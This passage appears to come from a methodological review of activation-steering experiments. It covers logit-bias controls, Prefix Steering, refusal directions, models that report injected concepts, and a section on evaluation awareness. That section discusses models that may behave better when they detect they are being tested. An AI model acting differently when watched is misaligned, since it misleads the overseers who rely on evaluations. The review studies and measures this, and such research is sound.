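Another baseline, suggested by the success of "To" in Qwen, is to start the unsteered model's answer with the opening that steering favours most and measure how much of the gain returns. The strictest version uses the same opening for every prompt.

Starting each of the unsteered model's answers with the first few words of the steered answer gives a stronger baseline but weaker evidence of a logit bias. The steered model may have produced different openings for different problems, and those differences could depend on later blocks. If the unsteered model does as well as the steered one with these openings, the words are enough to carry the effect from then on, but the test doesn't show how the vector produced them. Longer openings weaken the evidence further because they may contain part of the solution.

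If fixing the opening words recovers none of the steering effect, that doesn't rule out a logit bias. The bias may affect later words, such as the choice between "so" and "but" halfway through the response. The researcher can test this by forcing the model to begin with the unsteered opening and switching the vector on afterwards.

This baseline matters for Prefix Steering, a method that Zhu and Zhu (2026) describe in *One Token Can Be Enough* and that steers only at the beginning. It adds a vector at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the next few tokens. They tested spans of one and five tokens on two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

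Three of their five tasks concerned safety, sentiment and politeness. The other two used mathematics problems and required the final answer either in a box or in plain text. A short intervention often kept much of the control of steering at every token and reduced general accuracy less. In their example of single-token steering, the model answers a request for a drug synthesis with "Sorry" and continues to refuse after the steering has stopped.

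The comparison between steering durations depends on strength, because one strong intervention can partly replace many weak ones. Zhu and Zhu show that, for a single attention head and under simplifying assumptions, the strength needed for an equal effect depends on how much attention each position gets. If the last prompt token gets a quarter of the attention that all the steered positions get together, steering it alone takes roughly four times the strength to match steering them all. When they compared durations on OLMo 3 7B, they therefore chose a separate strength for each duration, taking the one that gave the most control on a tuning set while the model kept at least 80% of its original score on a general knowledge test.

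They also prove that steering can imitate an extra word in the prompt. The proof covers one attention head at a fixed layer, with the other states held constant. Part of the added vector changes how much attention the steered token gets, and the rest changes the value it supplies. Under a mild condition on the head's matrices, the head's output can exactly match what the extra word would have produced. The match gets worse as the state at the reading position changes, and it was generally less accurate when the prompt had more extra words. Steering at an early layer could therefore leave something in the cache that acts somewhat like an unseen prompt word. A vector added after the last block can't do this. If it is active only at the last prompt token, it changes only the choice of the first word.

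As Zhu and Zhu acknowledge, their experiments don't show whether a lasting effect comes from an altered internal state or from the words the model has already written. Comparing Prefix Steering with prompting doesn't settle this, because an instruction to refuse is different from an answer that already begins with "Sorry". Four runs could separate the two explanations:

| Cached states for the prompt | Opening words | What the run measures |
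|---|---|---|
| Steered | Steered | Prefix Steering |
| Unsteered | Steered | Effect of the words alone |
| Steered | Unsteered | Effect of the cache alone |
| Unsteered | Unsteered | No steering |

None of the runs is steered after the opening. For the refusal, the second run would probably be enough, since few answers that begin with "Sorry" go on to explain the synthesis. In the formatting tasks, the cache may well carry some of the effect, because the first words of a solution don't usually reveal whether its answer will appear in a box. But a first line in mathematical notation could make a boxed answer more likely than a first line in ordinary prose would.

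### Matching the test to the claim

Yuan and Vlachos propose a checklist for steering on tasks with fixed labels. It includes Cross-Rule Transfer, a comparison with a direct logit bias, and a count of each label before and after steering. It also includes measuring side effects with and without the switch that limits steering to certain items, and the cosine similarity between the vector and the label rows. Other claims need different evidence, and stronger claims usually need several tests together.

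| Claim | Minimum test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The vector's direction matters | Random vectors and another task's vector, all of equal length | They work as well |
| The vector acts as a logit bias | Matched logit bias on kinds of text left out of the fit | It explains much less than it does for the same vector after the last block |
| Later blocks contribute | Add the vector after the last block instead | The effect stays the same |
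| The vector does more than promote its top words | Rebuild it from those words and steer with the copy | The copy works as well |
| The vector does more than change the opening | One fixed opening for every prompt, without steering | The opening recovers the whole gain |
| Brief steering leaves a lasting internal state | Rebuild the cache from the same words | The continuation stays the same |
| The vector changes a topic or mood | Remove the target words, then test consequences on a fixed text in two opposite versions | The same answer gains in both versions |
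| The vector repairs reasoning | Cross-Rule Transfer and a fixed opening | Correct answers become wrong, or the opening works as well |
| Later layers use the edited state | Move-swap control | The answer doesn't change with the move |

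## How to read published steering experiments

Even without the weights or code, a reader can learn a lot from where the researchers added the vector and how they scored success. If the score depends on one word, a logit bias may explain the result, even if the vector is named after an abstract concept.

### Layer sweeps

In a layer sweep, researchers steer at one layer at a time and plot success against depth. The best layer depends on how they score success, so it may not be the layer where the model represents the concept.

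Some tests score only the next token, for example by comparing the answer letters A and B. A steering vector can raise one letter's score directly, without acting through later blocks. Vectors built from late activations are more likely to do this, because the late stream is closer to the form the output layer reads. Late layers can therefore score best in a sweep over layers through this direct effect alone, much as one vector got a perfect score by pushing Llama towards "contradiction".

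The choice of strength can also favour late layers. Some studies scale each vector to the average norm of the stream at its own layer. If that norm is 20 at layer 10 and 100 at the last layer, the late vector is five times as long as the early one and has several times the direct effect.

A push towards an answer such as "A" is less likely to raise the score when the model has to write a long answer freely, because it does little to help the model work out the solution. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction for Ouro-RLTT, a "looped" model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. One was to train a small adapter to raise the logit of the correct answer under teacher forcing, where the model reads a fixed text instead of writing its own. The seven methods changed the outputs, but none consistently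 changed the success rate on new questions.

The adapter was trained to raise the score of an answer after a given text, which doesn't guarantee that the model will write a text that leads to the answer. Kirin also found that the effect of an added direction lasted about 32 tokens, which may be too short to influence an answer at the end of a long solution. Another adapter, trained with reinforcement learning on whole answers, raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 held-out tasks. A modest benefit could easily go unnoticed in evaluations this small.

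Good results in free generation don't rule out a logit bias, though. The last-layer mathematics vector in Qwen improved long solutions mainly by making them start with "To". Poor results from steering late layers are ambiguous too, because a fixed bias acts on every word and may spoil a text that needed it only once. Results are easier to interpret when a study scores the same vectors on both answer letters and long answers. If steering a layer works well on answer letters but badly on long answers, there is little evidence that it does more than bias the letters.

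### Refusals and their opening words

Refusals tend to start with the same few words, so a vector can appear to make a model refuse when it only changes the opening words. In a 2024 study of refusals, Arditi and colleagues avoided directions from the layers near the output because those might affect only the opening words.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, examined a direction close to the output. The refusals are harmless ones, in which a model declines a factual question because it doesn't know the answer. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, many of them about events after its training data ends. The model refused 147 and answered 402 wrongly. Kazei then trained a linear classifier to tell these two groups apart from the final state at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything.

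The classifier's direction, which separated refusals from wrong answers, was largely a direction for the first word of a refusal. Applying the final norm and the unembedding to it gave the highest scores to ten tokens that were all forms of "as", followed by "there". Nearly all of the model's refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and "there" was the second most common opening.

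Kazei then added this direction to the stream after the last of Qwen's 28 blocks, at the last prompt token only. The test used 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and 30 that it had answered correctly. Strength is given here as a multiple of the stream's average norm, and the other figures are percentages of answers:

| Original answer | Outcome | No push | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
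| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 10 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| Wrong | Judged a refusal | 0 | 13 | 30 | 30 |
| Correct | Opens like a refusal | 0 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
| Correct | Judged correct | 100 | 87 | 57 | 53 |

Steering toward refusal succeeded 30% of the time when judged on the whole answer. Counting refusals by their first word would have given a success rate of 100%, because the model often wrote "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. The model still gave about half of its correct answers after the forced opening. Steering away from refusal on questions the model had refused mostly produced wrong answers, so removing the refusal did not reveal hidden knowledge.

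Kazei also forced the opening words without changing the hidden state, and about a third of the answers again became refusals. Kazei takes this as consistent with the whole effect passing through the first token. The effect could hardly have passed through anything else, because a vector added after the last block, and only at the last prompt token, can change only the choice of the first token. The control is still a useful check on the code, but it could have failed only if the steering and the forced prefix had used different openings.

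For the same reason, a large angle between two vectors is weak evidence here that they work by different mechanisms. Kazei found two more directions, one from a sparse autoencoder and one by directly maximising the probability of the openings. All three directions made the model open like a refusal and led to about the same share of refusals, even though they were 50 to 81 degrees apart.

Forcing the opening words of a refusal would be more informative in Gemma 2 2B, where Kazei added a direction at layer 19, several blocks before the output. The strongest push turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals, but its norm was many times that of the residual stream. Pushes at 0.3 and 0.9 times the stream's norm turned 30% and 40% into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random vectors of the same length. The later blocks may have helped Gemma continue refusing. Gemma may also just be more likely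 than Qwen to finish a refusal it has begun, and forcing the opening would show whether that tendency is enough to explain the result.

### Models that report an injected concept

In some experiments, researchers ask a model whether it notices the steering. Lindsey reported in 2025 that Claude models could sometimes detect a concept vector added to their residual stream and name the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies the same ability in open-weights models, mainly Gemma3-27B. The researchers made vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread" and "justice", and added them at layer 37 of 62. They told the model that it might have received an injected thought, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. Another model judged the replies.

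A logit bias could produce both parts of a correct reply, the "yes" and the name of the concept. A vector for "bread" is likely to promote the word "bread", and the paper treats naming the concept as possibly no more than a readout of the vector. It concentrates on detection, where the model has to say yes or no, but a vector that happens to promote "yes" would also produce correct detections.

The first control is to ask the same question with nothing injected. In these trials, Gemma never claimed to detect a thought, either on the standard prompt or on a variant that let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Without that option, a vector for bread might lead the model to claim a detection only because doing so allows it to write about bread. A vaguer question about whether the model noticed anything unusual produced more false positives and fewer detections.

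The false-positive rate measures how readily a model says "yes" in general. The pretrained version of Gemma, before any instruction training, reported a detection in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its "yes" answers gave no evidence of detection. But a false-positive rate of zero can't rule out that a concept vector itself makes "yes" more likely, because the vector is absent from trials without an injection. To test for this, one can inject the same vectors and ask unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", or reverse the original question so that "no" indicates a detection.

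*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* includes two tests aimed at this explanation. For the first, the researchers divided the concepts into those the model detected in at least 32% of trials and those it detected less often. They took the difference between the average vectors of the two groups as a single direction, then split each concept vector into its component along that direction and the remainder. Finally, they exchanged one part or the other with a concept from the opposite group:

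| Concepts | Original detection rate | Component exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Exchanging the component and exchanging the remainder had similar effects. If detection depended on this direction alone, the first exchange would have swapped the two groups' rates and the second would have done nothing. Under the logit lens, the direction also favoured words such as "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous", which doesn't look like a plain push towards "yes". One weakness of the test is that the direction is an estimate. If it differs from the true "yes" direction, the remainder will contain some of the push too.

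The second test is more convincing. For a pair of concepts $A$ and $B$, the researchers steered with $A - B$ and then with $B - A$. If a vector adds $b$ to the log-odds of "yes", reversing its sign subtracts $b$, so a fixed bias can favour "yes" in only one of the two directions. Yet both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected concepts.

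The final norm leaves open a weak alternative explanation, since a long vector flattens the output distribution and could make a sampled "yes" less rare in both directions. But this should affect both kinds of pair about equally if their vectors have similar lengths, and the gap between 23.3% and 3.2% is large. The researchers also traced detection to MLP sublayers about 70% of the way through the network, where features that respond to an injection suppress other features that favour "no". This is good evidence that the effect on detection is mediated, but it doesn't show the same for naming the concept, which the paper finds relies on largely separate mechanisms.

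The researchers also trained a single bias vector into the model, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without a meaningful rise in false positives. Unlike a concept vector, the bias vector is present in every trial, with or without an injection, so a large uniform push towards "yes" would have produced false positives. A moderate push might not have, if the model already gave "yes" clearly higher scores in trials with an injection. The trained vector may therefore have lowered the threshold for reporting something the model could already detect, which fits the paper's conclusion that default prompts understate this ability.

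### Evaluation awareness

A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may behave better when tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction that represents this distinction. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one version states that the model is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer, they took the difference between the two versions' average activations as the direction and scaled it to the stream's average norm.

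One study steered Qwen and Olmo models on 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. GPT-5.4 then scored each output for evaluation awareness: no sign (0), a weak or ambiguous sign (1), an explicit statement (2), or strategic adaptation to the test (3). Without steering, at least 93.9% of outputs from every model in the study scored zero.

The effect of steering depended strongly on the model and the layer. In Qwen3-8B, steering raised the average score by up to about 1.5 points, but only in a narrow band of layers. The largest rises were about 0.7 in Olmo3-7B Think and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B Think. In Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular across layers, and many settings produced empty outputs. Heidari and colleagues also tested earlier training stages of the Olmo models. In the pretrained models, the most responsive layers were scattered. After fine-tuning, fewer layers responded, and these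 stayed much the same through later training.

These curves are hard to interpret as a map of where the models represent evaluation. Each layer has its own vector and strength, so both change along with the number of remaining blocks. The sweeps also covered different layers, 0 to 32 in Qwen3-8B but only 22 to 40 in Olmo3-32B. Vector length alone doesn't explain the effect in the Olmo Think models or Qwen3-8B, because vectors of the same length pointing the opposite way changed the scores less.

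The score measures what the output reveals about awareness, and the average score doesn't show how scores vary across prompts. Heidari and colleagues interpret an average above 1 to mean that the model expresses some awareness on any prompt. But the average would also be 1.5 if half the outputs scored 3 and the other half scored 0.

A push towards words about testing could raise the score without changing how the model represents its situation. The prompts used to build the vector differ in exactly such words, and a model that has written "this may be a test" will probably keep writing about testing. Before steering, the models' position along the vector's direction barely predicted which outputs would mention a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models its peak was below that of a random direction. Steering made such mentions more common,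 which could reflect either a push towards those words or a change in how the models represent their situation.

A change in behaviour would be better evidence. MASK can measure whether a model asserts something it doesn't believe, but Heidari and colleagues used its prompts without scoring honesty. If steered models became more honest even with words such as "test" and "evaluation" banned, a direct push towards those words could not explain the change.

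### When a logit bias is enough

Making text simpler or more polite may not require changing a model's representations. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents SWAI, a method that changes only the logits. It starts from texts labelled by type, such as elementary, intermediate and advanced versions of news articles. It scores each token by how much more common it is in the target type than in the others, giving less weight to differences based on few occurrences. High-scoring tokens include "people", "very" and "because" for elementary text, and "Thanks" and "please" for polite text.

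At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the half with the higher scores. This multiplies the odds of a favoured token against an unfavoured one by about 4.5. A token can be in the top half in one context and not in another, so this isn't strictly a logit bias. But the scores never change, and the method doesn't change the hidden states.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged whether each text had the intended reading level or degree of politeness. GeDi and DExperts are older methods that adjust the logits using additional trained language models.

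| Method | Reading level | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1 | 56.7 |
| GeDi | 39.0 | 22.1 |
| DExperts | 35.1 | 68.8 |
| SWAI | 84.5 | 77.2 |

The prompting baseline is weak because An and colleagues used pretrained models without instruction tuning, which often follow requests poorly. They also allowed longer outputs for more advanced reading levels, which may have given the judge a clue. But it clearly mattered which words received which scores. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the tokens and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points for reading level and by 25 to 36 points for politeness. When they used the scores for advanced text on elementary targets, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. Three human annotators recognised the intended reading level in 63% to 78% of SWAI's texts, depending on the level.

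An and colleagues argue that activation steering is less convenient because it requires a choice of layer and may damage fluency. They did not compare it with SWAI, so their results don't show which works better. SWAI also needs a suitable strength. Its accuracy on reading level was 64.7% with a bias of 1.0, peaked at 1.5 and fell at 2.0. On politeness, its text was less predictable to a language model than text from prompting (a perplexity of 25.9 against 18.6), which may indicate a loss of fluency.

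If a table of word scores can change reading level and politeness this much, simpler or more polite output is weak evidence that a steering vector changed what the model represents. A researcher who only wants that kind of output can start with the table, which is easy to inspect and requires no access to the hidden states.

This approach is less suited to toxicity. SWAI's overall accuracy was 78.3%, close to DExperts' 76.9%. When An and colleagues tested control in both directions, the judge rated only 38% of the texts meant to be toxic as toxic. The tokens most typical of toxic text in their data include insults, but also "her", "black" and "women". A fixed bias against all of them would also make harmless sentences about women less likely. A vector that reduced insults without affecting such sentences would have to distinguish between contexts, which a fixed list of words cannot do.
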